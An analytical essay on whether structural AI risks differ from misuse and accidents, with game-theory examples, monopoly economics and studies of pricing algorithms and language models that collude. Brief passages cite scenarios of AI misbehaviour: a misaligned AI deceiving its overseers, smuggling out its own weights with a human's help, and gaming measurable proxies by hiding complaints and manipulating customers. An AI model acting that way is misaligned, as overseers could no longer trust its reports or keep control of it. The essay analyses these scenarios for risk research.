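# Can structural risks from AI be separated from misuse and accidents?

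## What are misuse, accident and structural risks?

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort them by cause. A criminal who clones a woman's voice with an AI tool, then phones her father and talks him into sending money, is misusing AI. If a self-driving car misreads the road and hits another car, which nobody wanted, that is an accident. Structural risks arise from the incentives and circumstances that shape many actors' decisions. For example, AI could become so good at finding missiles and submarines that a nuclear-armed state fears losing its whole arsenal in a surprise attack. In a crisis, its leaders would then be under pressure to strike first. War would become more likely even though the software works as its makers intended and the leaders want only to defend their country.

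Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article published in February 2019 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. The nuclear example is theirs, and they say its plausibility remains to be seen.

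They define misuse risk as the possibility that people use AI unethically. They consider malicious use the clearest case, but their definition doesn't require malice. One of their examples is the use of deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic recordings or pictures, to disrupt politics or run phishing scams. They define accident risk as the risk of harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

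### Where the two-way split came from

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe described dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents as the prevailing approach. This division grew out of two bodies of research on different concerns.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the standard account of accidents. It defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from a poorly designed AI system. Its main example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or switch off its own vision because it is rewarded for seeing no mess. In both cases the designers had a harmless task in mind but made a mistake in specifying the objective, supervising the system or training it. The paper does not take up deliberate harm. Near the end it lists "abuse", the use of machine learning to attack or harm people,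 as a related topic, and it lists the economic and social consequences of machine learning separately, under "policy".

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) address deliberate harm. They define malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and contrast it with the subject of AI safety research, which they say deals with unintended harm. They exclude from both categories "system-level threats" that come from the interaction of actors who are not malicious, such as developers who skimp on safety because they are racing each other, or conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act too fast. They call these threats real, important and urgent, but beyond the scope of their report. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who was a co-author of the report, wrote their article about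 much the same threats a year later.

So the people who divided AI risks into accidents and misuse knew that the division left some risks out. *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* (2017), an essay that urged the AI safety community to speak more of "AI accidents", already listed a third risk besides accidents and deliberate misuse, which was harm from AI that people use as intended. It gave mass unemployment after automation as the example and failures of coordination as a possible source.

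The meaning of "accident" still varies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws on the 2016 account but uses "accidental" for unintended harm in general, including harm from a system that carries out its task effectively. Dafoe's later essay *AI Governance* (2020) adds the condition that the developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented the harm. If every unintended harm is an accident and every intended harm is misuse, the two categories cover all harms by definition, and structural risk can only be a subdivision. The case for a third category therefore depends on a narrower sense of "accident", in which a system must behave in ways that its makers or users did not intend, so that a harm could be neither an accident nor misuse.

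### The last step in a causal chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that analysts who think in terms of misuse and accident tend to look only at the last step in the causal chain leading to a harm, where a person misused the technology or a system went wrong. Policy then focuses on that step, through ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for whoever was culpable. Often the chain is much longer, and governments or companies could have intervened at many earlier points.

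Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the outbreak of the First World War. The European powers' railway timetables interlocked, so a government that wanted to mobilise had to decide quickly and mobilise everything or nothing. On a prominent interpretation, this helped to cause and widen a war that many scholars think resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. The railways could have this effect without being misused or malfunctioning. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered, so the example shows what a structural harm would look like but is weak evidence that one occurred.

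In 2020, Dafoe chose an example with firmer history, the combustion engine. He traces urban sprawl and climate change to it, among other harms, and remarks that it is hard to fault any one individual or group for them. It is also hard to find a single agent whose changed behaviour would have averted them. But the example supports a slightly weaker claim than it may seem to, because many drivers and oil companies could each bear part of the blame for climate change even though no single one caused it.

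Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche comparison is the one later writers have repeated most. They suggest that it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, explains that many hikers might set off the avalanche, so a warden who relies on stopping hikers has to stop every one of them. The post calls the slope a structural cause, meaning an incentive that makes people more likely to take harmful actions even when they are competent and well-intentioned.

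Misuse, accident and structural risks differ in what would have to change for the risk to fall. Misuse might become less likely if a malicious individual had different motives or less access to the technology, and an accident might become less likely if an engineer were more patient or more competent. In both cases, a change in one agent could significantly reduce the chance of harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations such a change would leave the risk about the same, a contrast social scientists describe as one between agency and structure. They conclude that some risks call for norms and institutions that shift many people's behaviour together.

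They organise the subject around two questions. One is how AI changes structure, meaning whether it shifts political, social or economic conditions in ways that push even competent and well-meaning decision-makers into harmful or risky choices. The nuclear case is one example. Another is the worry that AI will help attackers more than defenders in computer networks, so that states feel they must break into each other's systems before a crisis starts. Outside the military field, they mention monopoly, because AI might bring increasing returns to scale and so favour big companies; the loss of privacy, because AI might make data easier to collect and sell; and job losses, where machines have become a more attractive investment than workers.

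The other question is how existing structures change what people do with AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, on autonomous weapons. Work knew that such weapons carry a significant risk of accidents. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. A malfunction in a weapon deployed for that reason would be an accident, and competition would help explain it.

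Much later confusion comes from treating these two questions as one. Analysts who ask how AI changes structure may find harms that are neither misuse nor accident, while those who ask how structure changes AI mostly find causes of accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that structures can be important causes of risks that look at first like straightforward accidents or misuse, and they present structure as a perspective to use alongside the other two. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* goes further and warns against treating structural risk as a fixed list, since one can examine any risk for its structural causes.

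### How current schemes divide the same ground

Most people who use the term now treat it as a category anyway, or use a similar one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper distinguishes four areas of risk. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, uses three categories.

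| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse: people use AI unethically, most clearly out of malice | Misuse: a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | Misuse: actors deliberately use AI to cause harm |
| Accident: an AI system behaves in unintended ways | Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing it | Malfunctions: systems fail, or behave in unexpected and harmful ways |
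| Structural perspective: incentives and circumstances push people towards harmful choices | Structural risks: harm from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, with no single agent at fault | Systemic risks: harm from widespread deployment across society and the economy |

The rows match only roughly. DeepMind's researchers split the old accident category according to what the AI system knows. A system is misaligned if it gives its overseers a persuasive answer that it knows to be wrong. It has made a mistake if it overloads a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The researchers make this split because they group risks by the remedies that work against them, and stopping an adversary takes different defences from preventing an error. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment, and leave structural risks out of scope partly because these often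 need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply alone.

The categories in the bottom row match least closely. Bengio and his co-authors define systemic risk by how widely people deploy AI, and give as examples its effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, such as a decline in critical thinking among people who rely on AI tools. Structural risk is about incentives and circumstances, and can arise without widespread deployment. For example, two laboratories may race each other and cut corners until one of them loses control of a system. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.) The 2026 report's list omits privacy only because the report has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition, limited to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

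Shah's team write that their grouping of risks is "not a categorization", because the areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. In their example, a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which would be both misuse and misalignment. Bengio's team make the same disclaimer and add that risks may cut across several categories.

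### Gaps, overlaps and vague borders

Those disclaimers contain two separate admissions, and there is a third that neither team makes. Four terms from logic help distinguish the three.

Categories are exhaustive if every case falls into at least one of them. Bins for paper and glass are not exhaustive, because a banana skin belongs in neither, but adding a bin for everything else would make them so. Categories are disjoint, or mutually exclusive, if no case falls into more than one, just as no birthday falls in both March and April. They overlap if some case clearly belongs to more than one, as a woman can be both a teacher and a mother. A category has a vague boundary if no fact settles whether some borderline cases belong to it. A man of two metres is tall and a man of a metre and a half is not, but for somebody in between, measuring his height more accurately may not settle whether he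 is tall.

Overlap between categories is different from vagueness, though the two are easy to confuse. A woman who teaches and has two sons is clearly both a teacher and a mother, so those categories overlap without being vague. The border between child and adult is vague in ordinary speech, but nobody is clearly both.

Applied to AI, the terms raise three questions. The first is whether misuse and accident leave out any harms. One harm that involves no unethical use and no unintended behaviour would show that they do, no matter how many other harms turn out to be mixtures. The second is whether misuse, accident and structural risk overlap. A single event that clearly belongs to two of them would show that they do, but it would not show that purely structural harm does not exist. The third is whether the borders between them are vague. Showing this requires a case that we still cannot classify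 when we know all the relevant facts.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* holds that risks with structural causes overlap as a group with misuse and accident, but that some of these risks, including more monopolistic markets and the erosion of privacy through surveillance, need not involve any malintent or incompetence. Malintent is the wish to bring about the harm, and incompetence is a failure of skill, care or judgement that a capable actor in the same position would have avoided. The two claims are consistent, because a group can overlap with misuse and accident even if some of its members do not. But the paper gives monopoly and surveillance one line each, without an argument, and claims only that they could arise without malintent or incompetence, not that they have.

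## Can AI do serious harm when nobody means harm and nobody makes a mistake?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe support the idea of structural harm with examples rather than a formal argument, but the examples share a pattern:

1. Each actor does what is best for it, and none of them wants the harm.
2. Each actor judges its situation correctly.
3. Each AI system works as its makers and users intend.
4. The actors' choices add up to a serious harm all the same.

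If even one case can meet all four conditions, misuse and accidents don't cover every way AI could cause harm. A reader could accept that and still doubt that AI has caused serious harm in this way, or ever will.

### Ten firms and a safety check

Suppose ten firms sell similar AI products. Before a release, each firm can run a safety check or skip it. A firm that skips the check gains 3 because its product reaches the market sooner, but every firm, including the one that skipped, loses 1 because customers come to trust all such products a little less. So a firm ends up 2 better off by skipping the check than by running it, whatever the other nine do.

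| Number of firms that skip | Result for a firm that skips | Result for a firm that runs the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 9 | −6 | −9 |
| 10 | −7 | – |

All ten firms skip the check, and each ends at minus 7 (a gain of 3 less a cost of 10). If all ten had run it, each would have ended at 0. A scrupulous firm can do little by running the check alone. It would end at minus 9, and the cost to each firm would fall only from 10 to 9. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

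None of the ten miscalculated or wanted the others to lose. Changing the payoffs would help. If a regulator fined anyone who skipped the check 2.5, running it would be the better choice for all ten, even if their judgement and motives stayed the same. Shah and colleagues define structural risks in nearly these terms, as harms that a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented.

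The example does not clearly meet the third condition, though. When firms skip safety checks, the obvious danger is that a product malfunctions, and that harm would be an accident even if competition helped cause it. For the harm not to be an accident, the products must do damage while working properly. Suppose they are AI callers that sell insurance by phone, and the skipped check is a review that would have limited how many people they call. Every caller does what its firm intends, but together they make so many calls that people stop answering their phones, and all ten firms lose business.

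Unanswered phones are a nuisance rather than a serious harm, but the arithmetic is the same when the stakes are higher. A serious harm could therefore arise in the same way, so the four conditions can all hold at once.

We need evidence to know how often real firms face such payoffs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. It adds that many harms fall on outsiders, such as the victims of fake intimate images. When outsiders bear the whole cost, the firms face no dilemma, since each ends up 3 ahead and has no reason to want an agreement. Whether a firm that knows this is innocent is a separate question. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected market forces to push firms to release models even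 when they know internally that outsized harms are probable.

Competition doesn't always lead companies to neglect safety. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) observes that drug companies also gain from being first but have not raced to the bottom on safety. He suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have kept minimum safety standards high enough. In the ten-firm example, this would be like having the fine already in place.

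### Nuclear weapons that are no longer hidden

According to the usual theory of deterrence, hidden weapons help keep the peace. If a state could still retaliate after a surprise attack, its rivals have no reason to launch one, so its own leaders have no reason to hurry in a crisis. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example, AI removes that security by making the weapons easier to find.

By finding a rival's hidden weapons, AI could push a peaceful government towards war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would suffer 100 units of damage if its rival struck first. While the rival's weapons are hidden, striking first would also bring 100 units of damage, because the rival would retaliate in full. Waiting is then the better choice unless an attack is certain. Now suppose AI finds most of the rival's weapons, so that a first strike would destroy them and the retaliation would do only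 40 units of damage. The expected damage from waiting is 100 multiplied by the chance that the rival strikes, so striking first becomes the better choice once that chance passes 40 per cent. The rival's leaders can make the same calculation, and each side knows that the other is making it. This makes an attack more likely, and the chance can rise above 40 per cent even though both governments would prefer to wait.

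Each of the ten firms does better by skipping the check whatever its competitors do, but a government that strikes first acts on a belief about its rival that may be false. If the rival never meant to attack, the government has misjudged its situation, and the second condition fails. The argument holds only if the condition is weakened to require that each actor judge as well as a capable actor could on the same evidence. A leader with a false belief could then meet the condition if any competent leader would have shared that belief. But historians would have to decide whether the leader's fear was reasonable, which is much harder than determining a firm's payoffs.

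Little of this scenario has been observed. States do rely on hidden forces, and software does help analysts sift sensor data. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe support the claim that this could make arsenals findable only by citing what "some analysts" think might happen. It is also conjecture that frightened leaders would then strike first. No nuclear-armed state has ever made a nuclear first strike on another, so there is no record to test this against. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also allow that a crisis could escalate out of malice. The war would count as purely structural only if it grew out of a crisis that no aggressor had started.

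*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes a version of the case in which states use AI to find and sabotage each other's launch facilities. The post lists this among the harms that need not involve malintent, but sabotage is a hostile act whatever its motive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's version is more suitable because it requires only fear.

### Competition to hand over decisions

The other case is slower. If AI systems come to make commercial decisions faster and better than managers do, a firm that keeps people in charge will lose contracts to firms that don't. Every firm gradually hands more decisions to AI, and people end up with little say in an economy that used to depend on them.

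Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) tells this story several times with different details. In one version, software replaces managers first and engineers later, and in another it starts with the engineers. In a third, banks automate to keep pace, and governments demand more reports from the automated companies, but countries with strict rules relax them after losing business to countries with looser ones. In each version, the companies come to trade mainly with one another, and eventually they use up the farmland and drinking water that people need to live.

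Critch varies the details to show that they hardly matter. He calls such a sequence a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out the steps. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and he catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, says that in these cases the structure of the market, such as whether there are monopolies or unions, explains the outcome better than what particular firms do.

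Critch does not think this clears the individual agents of responsibility. He writes that one could also attribute the catastrophe to many agents who each played a significant part, and that the two accounts are as compatible as chemistry and biology. So a harm can have a structural explanation and still consist entirely of the actions of particular people and machines.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the outcome could be bad even if the machines serve their owners. It says that economies and states have served people partly because they needed them. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and people spend those wages on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. If AI does the work, economies and states will need people less. The paper compares the result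 with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. It argues that redistribution would probably not solve the problem, because people would then rely for their income on a state that no longer depended on them.

### Do the machines in these stories work as intended?

*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes a similar decline with a different cause. Christiano argues that machine learning is better at achieving goals that people can measure than the goals behind them. For example, it can reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime. He therefore expects police forces, companies and legislatures that rely on it to drift towards whatever improves their figures, and eventually towards hiding complaints and manipulating customers. Some states may slow down, but he expects them to fall behind economically and militarily.

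*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* cites the first part of Christiano's essay as a risk that can play out without malintent or incompetence, and concludes that it is disjoint from misuse and accident. Even if the people in the story are blameless, that conclusion doesn't follow. Christiano presents the story as what happens if we fail to solve "intent alignment", roughly the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. A police system that is meant to cut crime but suppresses complaints instead is not behaving as its makers intended. That is an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, caused by the kind of badly chosen objective that Amodei's team put at the centre of their account of accidents. Critch's stories are weak examples of harm without accident for the same reason. The companies in them run on opaque objectives left over from training, and their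 own boards can't tell whether the companies are still serving humanity.

Kulveit and his co-authors come closest to meeting the third condition. They say the drift can occur while each AI system follows the local specification of its goals. For example, a board might tell its AI to stop waiting for approval because the delays lose contracts. If the AI obeyed and rival boards gave the same order, soon no board would be able to follow what its company was doing. But a system can follow its specification exactly and still do something its makers never meant, so this wording doesn't quite guarantee that the systems work as intended.

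In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, Tom Davidson (2025) argues that the paper's most convincing scenarios either depend on misaligned AI or leave some people in power over the rest. Even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control while truthful AI advisers were warning them about it. He accepts that some scenarios in which everyone loses power to well-aligned AI are coherent, but guesses that they are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

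That figure is only a guess. If Davidson is right about the rest, he has undermined the forecast that all of humanity will lose power, but the general argument still holds, and he provides a better example of it. He thinks elites might let markets and culture take their course, so that most people lose their influence without anyone trying to take it from them. The systems could work exactly as their owners wished, and the harm to everybody else would still be serious.

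In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes scenarios like Kulveit's for counting only the feedback that makes matters worse and treating society as passive. As examples of resistance, he cites the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who struck for rules on AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

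Resistance of this kind would change how likely the outcome is, but not whether it is logically possible. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit's team also anticipated part of his objection, arguing that companies will use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, that AI surveillance could help governments stop protests early, and that countries which hold back will lose ground to those which don't. They therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. Neither side can yet measure whether resistance is stronger than these pressures. Kulveit's team suggest research to track the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, but they report no figures.

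The start of the process is observable. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026), on the website of Australia's industry department, opens by saying that organisations are rapidly deploying AI agents. Companies already lobby against some AI regulation, as Kulveit's team note, and states compete over AI research. It is still conjecture that firms which keep people in charge will become uncompetitive across most of the economy, and that governments will neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need, although the oil states are a partial precedent for such neglect. The last step, in which nobody manages to stop the process, is the most speculative.

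### Is a failure to coordinate a mistake?

The ten firms could have agreed to run the check, or a government could have made them. A sceptic will therefore object to the whole argument, saying that if somebody should have organised cooperation and didn't, then somebody was incompetent after all.

Advocates of the structural view provide some of the evidence for this. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that within a country, the biggest obstacle to changing incentives tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competency. In the survey of 272 experts, one respondent believed industry could do "very easy things" to cool the race. Coordination among the leading states and companies looks easy to Davidson, because there are few of them and they deal with each other repeatedly.

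The ten-firm example supports Davidson's point about repetition. Suppose the firms face the same choice every year, and each promises to run the check for as long as all the others do. A firm that cheats gains 2 in the first year, then loses 7 every year after that because the others stop running the check too. Cheating benefits the firm only if it cares less than two-ninths as much about each year as about the year before, which would be very short-sighted. The firms don't need to be unanimous either. If four of them sign a binding pact to run the check and the other six keep skipping it, the four end at minus 6 instead of minus 7.

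The usual reply is that a group can fail even if none of its members has, just as a committee can be slow even if none of its members is. It is therefore a fallacy to infer from a bad joint result that some member blundered. If the best managers in the world ran any one of the ten firms, they would still skip the check in a single round with no way to make a deal, so its current managers are not incompetent. Nobody runs the ten firms as a group, so the failure can't be blamed on incompetence in that role either.

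The sceptic's standard is also too broad. If a harm counts as a mistake whenever some authority could have prevented it, a burglary is a mistake by the police. Most people would say that the burglar meant to steal, even if the police were also incompetent. Similarly, a regulator's incompetence would not turn a structural harm into an accident as Zwetsloot and Dafoe define it, because the AI systems may have worked perfectly. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, likewise lists competitive dynamics and governance failure as separate entries. A harm can therefore fall outside misuse and accident even when somebody made a mistake.

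The reply is weaker on the claim that nobody made a mistake. It works for the ten firms because the example allows each of them only two moves. Real managers can also propose a common standard, publish their test results or ask for regulation. If such a proposal lowers a firm's payoff by 0.1 and has a 5 per cent chance of getting all ten to run the check, the firm's expected gain is 5 per cent of 7, or 0.35. That outweighs the loss, so a firm that keeps quiet has made a poor decision by its own standards. A firm that tried and failed would have made no mistake. Calling a real case free of error therefore requires knowing what the actors attempted, and neither Critch's stories nor Kulveit's paper gives that much detail about particular firms.

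The reply is weaker still where somebody has both the power and the duty to act. A national regulator that could fine the ten firms but doesn't bother is a single actor, and a more capable regulator would have done better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though it finds limited evidence of how well these work in the long run. If they work, it will be harder to excuse firms elsewhere that never tried them.

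The reply is stronger when applied to states, because no legitimate authority above them could impose a rule. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that rivals have sometimes reached agreement anyway, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. Such agreements need a shared definition of the problem, a consensus on what to prohibit, technical means of monitoring compliance and political means of punishing violations. Inspectors can count missile interceptors, but they would have trouble finding software that picks out submarines from sensor data, because it could run on almost any server. Two capable governments might both want to ban such software but refuse to sign a treaty because neither could tell whether the other was complying.

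## Does AI-driven monopoly need malice or error?

A firm can come to dominate a market simply by growing, so monopoly is a natural candidate for a purely structural harm. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests that AI could lead to monopoly by making it easier to coordinate work inside a company, which may let big companies produce more cheaply than small ones. A standard economic model of how many firms a market can hold shows what would have to be true for this to end in monopoly.

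### When a market has room for only one firm

Suppose identical firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to make. The price falls as their total output, Q, rises, so each unit sells for 100 − Q more than it costs to make. A firm that makes q units earns (100 − Q) × q before paying a fixed cost, which is the same however much it makes.

Making one more unit earns a firm a margin of 100 − Q but lowers the price of its other q units by 1 each. Its profit is therefore highest when q equals 100 − Q. With N firms, Q is N × q, so q is 100/(N + 1). The margin is the same number, so each firm earns 10,000/(N + 1)² before its fixed cost. Economists call this Cournot competition, after the French mathematician who worked it out in 1838.

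| Number of firms | Margin on each unit | Earnings per firm before fixed cost | Total gain to customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 33 | 1,111 | 2,222 |
| 3 | 25 | 625 | 2,813 |
| 4 | 20 | 400 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 17 | 278 | 3,472 |

The last column adds up the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay.

Firms keep entering as long as their earnings cover the fixed cost. If the fixed cost is 400, the market holds four firms, and the fourth just breaks even. If the fixed cost is 1,600, the first firm makes a profit of 900, but each firm would lose 489 if a second entered. So nobody else enters, the margin is 50 instead of the 20 it is with four firms, and customers gain 1,250 instead of 3,200.

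Monopoly can arise without malice or error, at least in theory. In this market, the monopolist hasn't threatened anyone, and the firms that stay out have calculated correctly. If the fixed cost is the cost of training an AI model, the model may also work perfectly.

Training is plausibly such a cost, because a developer pays for it once however many customers it serves. But firms take on a bigger fixed cost only in return for something, such as a better product or a lower unit cost. Suppose AI raises the fixed cost from 400 to 1,600 but also widens the gap between a and c from 100 to 120. Each of two firms would then earn 14,400/9, or 1,600, which just covers the fixed cost, so both could stay. AI shrinks the number of firms only if it raises fixed costs faster than it raises the earnings available to pay them.

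The monopoly is also less clearly harmful than it looks. If the fixed cost is 1,600 and the gap is 100, forcing a second firm into the market would give customers another 972 but cost the firms 1,878, mostly because they would pay for the same training twice. A price cap would do better. If a regulator held the margin to 20, the monopolist would sell 80 units and earn exactly the 1,600 it needs, and customers would gain 3,200 in total, as much as they would from four competing firms. So the harm comes from the monopolist's price rather than from the lack of rivals.

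### Pricing programs that learn not to undercut

Several firms can also act together to charge the price a monopolist would. Managers who agree to do this are running a cartel, which is illegal in most rich countries. The worry about AI is that firms could let software set their prices and end up with cartel prices that nobody agreed to.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in a simulated market with two sellers. Each seller used a simple learning program of a kind called Q-learning. The program keeps a table of estimates of how profitable each price would be in each situation. A situation here was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, that makes 15 × 15 situations and 3,375 entries in the table. After each period, the program updates one entry:

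new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, which was 0.95, sets how much weight it gives future profit. The programs chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on their tables. They had no instruction to collude and no way to communicate.

The algorithms still learned to charge high prices. Their profits were 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the level of ordinary competition to that of a perfect cartel, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented.

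High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a badly trained program might not have learned that it could gain by undercutting its rival. Calvano's team therefore waited until the prices had settled, then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In a typical case where both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period. Both prices then usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut lost money for the program that made it. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that neither program could respond to a price cut, most of the extra profit disappeared.

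Economists still disagree about how to read such results. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews the dispute and cites several papers in which prices that look collusive arise because the programs explored too little, or because of the learning rule itself. The dispute matters here because the harm to customers is an accident if a program charges too much after learning badly, but not if the program is working properly and has correctly learned that undercutting doesn't pay. Calvano's programs seem closer to the second description. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, both programs were making the best possible reply to each other in about half of the sessions, and failing to do so reduced their profit by only 0.2 per cent on average.

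A more practical objection is that the algorithms learned very slowly, and few real markets stay stable for long enough. In one typical setting, prices took 850,000 periods to settle, which is about 590 days if sellers change their prices every minute and more than 2,000 years if they change them daily.

### Petrol stations and language models

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had no list of the stations that bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, the researchers used adoption by a station's headquarters to predict adoption by the station.

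They found that margins rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. Where there were two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins in two-station markets rose by 28 per cent if both stations adopted and did not change if only one did. Pump prices rose by much less, because the margin is only part of the price. If the software only helped stations judge what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that it weakened competition. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software, and price data can't show whether the owners hoped for this result when they bought it.

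Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of both sellers in the market that Calvano's team had used. They ran it 42 times for 300 periods each, with plain English instructions to maximise long-run profit. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. The models charged more than the competitive price under both prompts the researchers tried. The average price was 1.69 when the prompt mentioned that lower prices sell more goods. Prices were higher, and profits were close to a monopolist's, when the prompt just stressed profit a second time.

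The models set high prices partly to avoid price wars. When the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the model set higher prices. In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the prompt that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, so the effect persisted after two years of progress in AI.

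Other experiments suggest the effect is easy to disrupt. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used DeepSeek-R1, a model anyone can download. Two sellers instructed to pursue long-run profit charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10 per cent when one seller was instructed to pursue only short-run profit, and to 7 per cent when one could see less of its rival's past prices. The markup rose to 36 per cent with three sellers, but was 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five.

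Lee's results make it harder to rely on a variety of models, or on having four sellers, to prevent collusion. Lee ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies. When all four sellers used Anthropic's model, they captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a cartel, compared with 72 per cent for Google's model and 24 per cent for DeepSeek's. Mixing models did not generally reduce collusion, although markets where each seller used a different model were less collusive than the average single-model market. So the choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the number of sellers. All of these results come from laboratory experiments, and Keppo and colleagues note that companies started using language models for pricing too recently to have produced much public data.

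High prices should also attract new rivals. In the earlier market with a fixed cost of 400, if the four firms' programs settled on the monopoly price, the firms would share 2,500, or 625 each, which would leave room for a fifth firm and a sixth. If Keppo's team are right about the effect of the number of firms, collusion would then become harder to sustain. The programs are therefore most dangerous where high fixed costs already keep the number of firms down.

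### Did the programs do what their owners wanted?

Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who doesn't want to overcharge and asks ChatGPT whether it would lead him to collude with other sellers. When the researchers asked this in October 2024, the answer was no. If several such merchants trusted that answer, their customers could still pay collusive prices, even though every merchant acted in good faith.

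This is good evidence that malice isn't necessary, but weaker evidence for a purely structural harm. If a merchant asks for assurance that his software won't collude and it does, the software is behaving in a way he didn't intend, which is an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. But if he wanted as much profit as possible and didn't care how the software found it, the software is working as intended. Merchants in these two situations could be running the same model with the same prompt and charging the same price.

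OpenAI's model in Lee's experiment is a clearer example of an accident. When all four sellers used it, the prices customers paid drifted so far above the monopoly level that the sellers captured none of the extra profit.

The market with room for only one firm is therefore the better example of a monopoly that is nobody's fault, because it doesn't depend on what anyone expected the software to do.

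### Keeping rivals out on purpose

The same model shows why firms might pursue monopoly deliberately. Suppose the fixed cost is 900, so the market supports two firms, each making a profit of 211. Either firm would make 1,600 alone, so it could offer the other 1,000 for its business and still keep 600. But a new firm could then enter and make 211, so the buyer has to find a way to keep newcomers out.

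A monopolist can keep a newcomer out with exclusive contracts. If the contracts put a fifth of the customers out of reach, the newcomer can earn only four-fifths of 1,111, or 889, which no longer covers its fixed cost. The contracts don't need to cover most of the market, only enough of it to make entry unprofitable.

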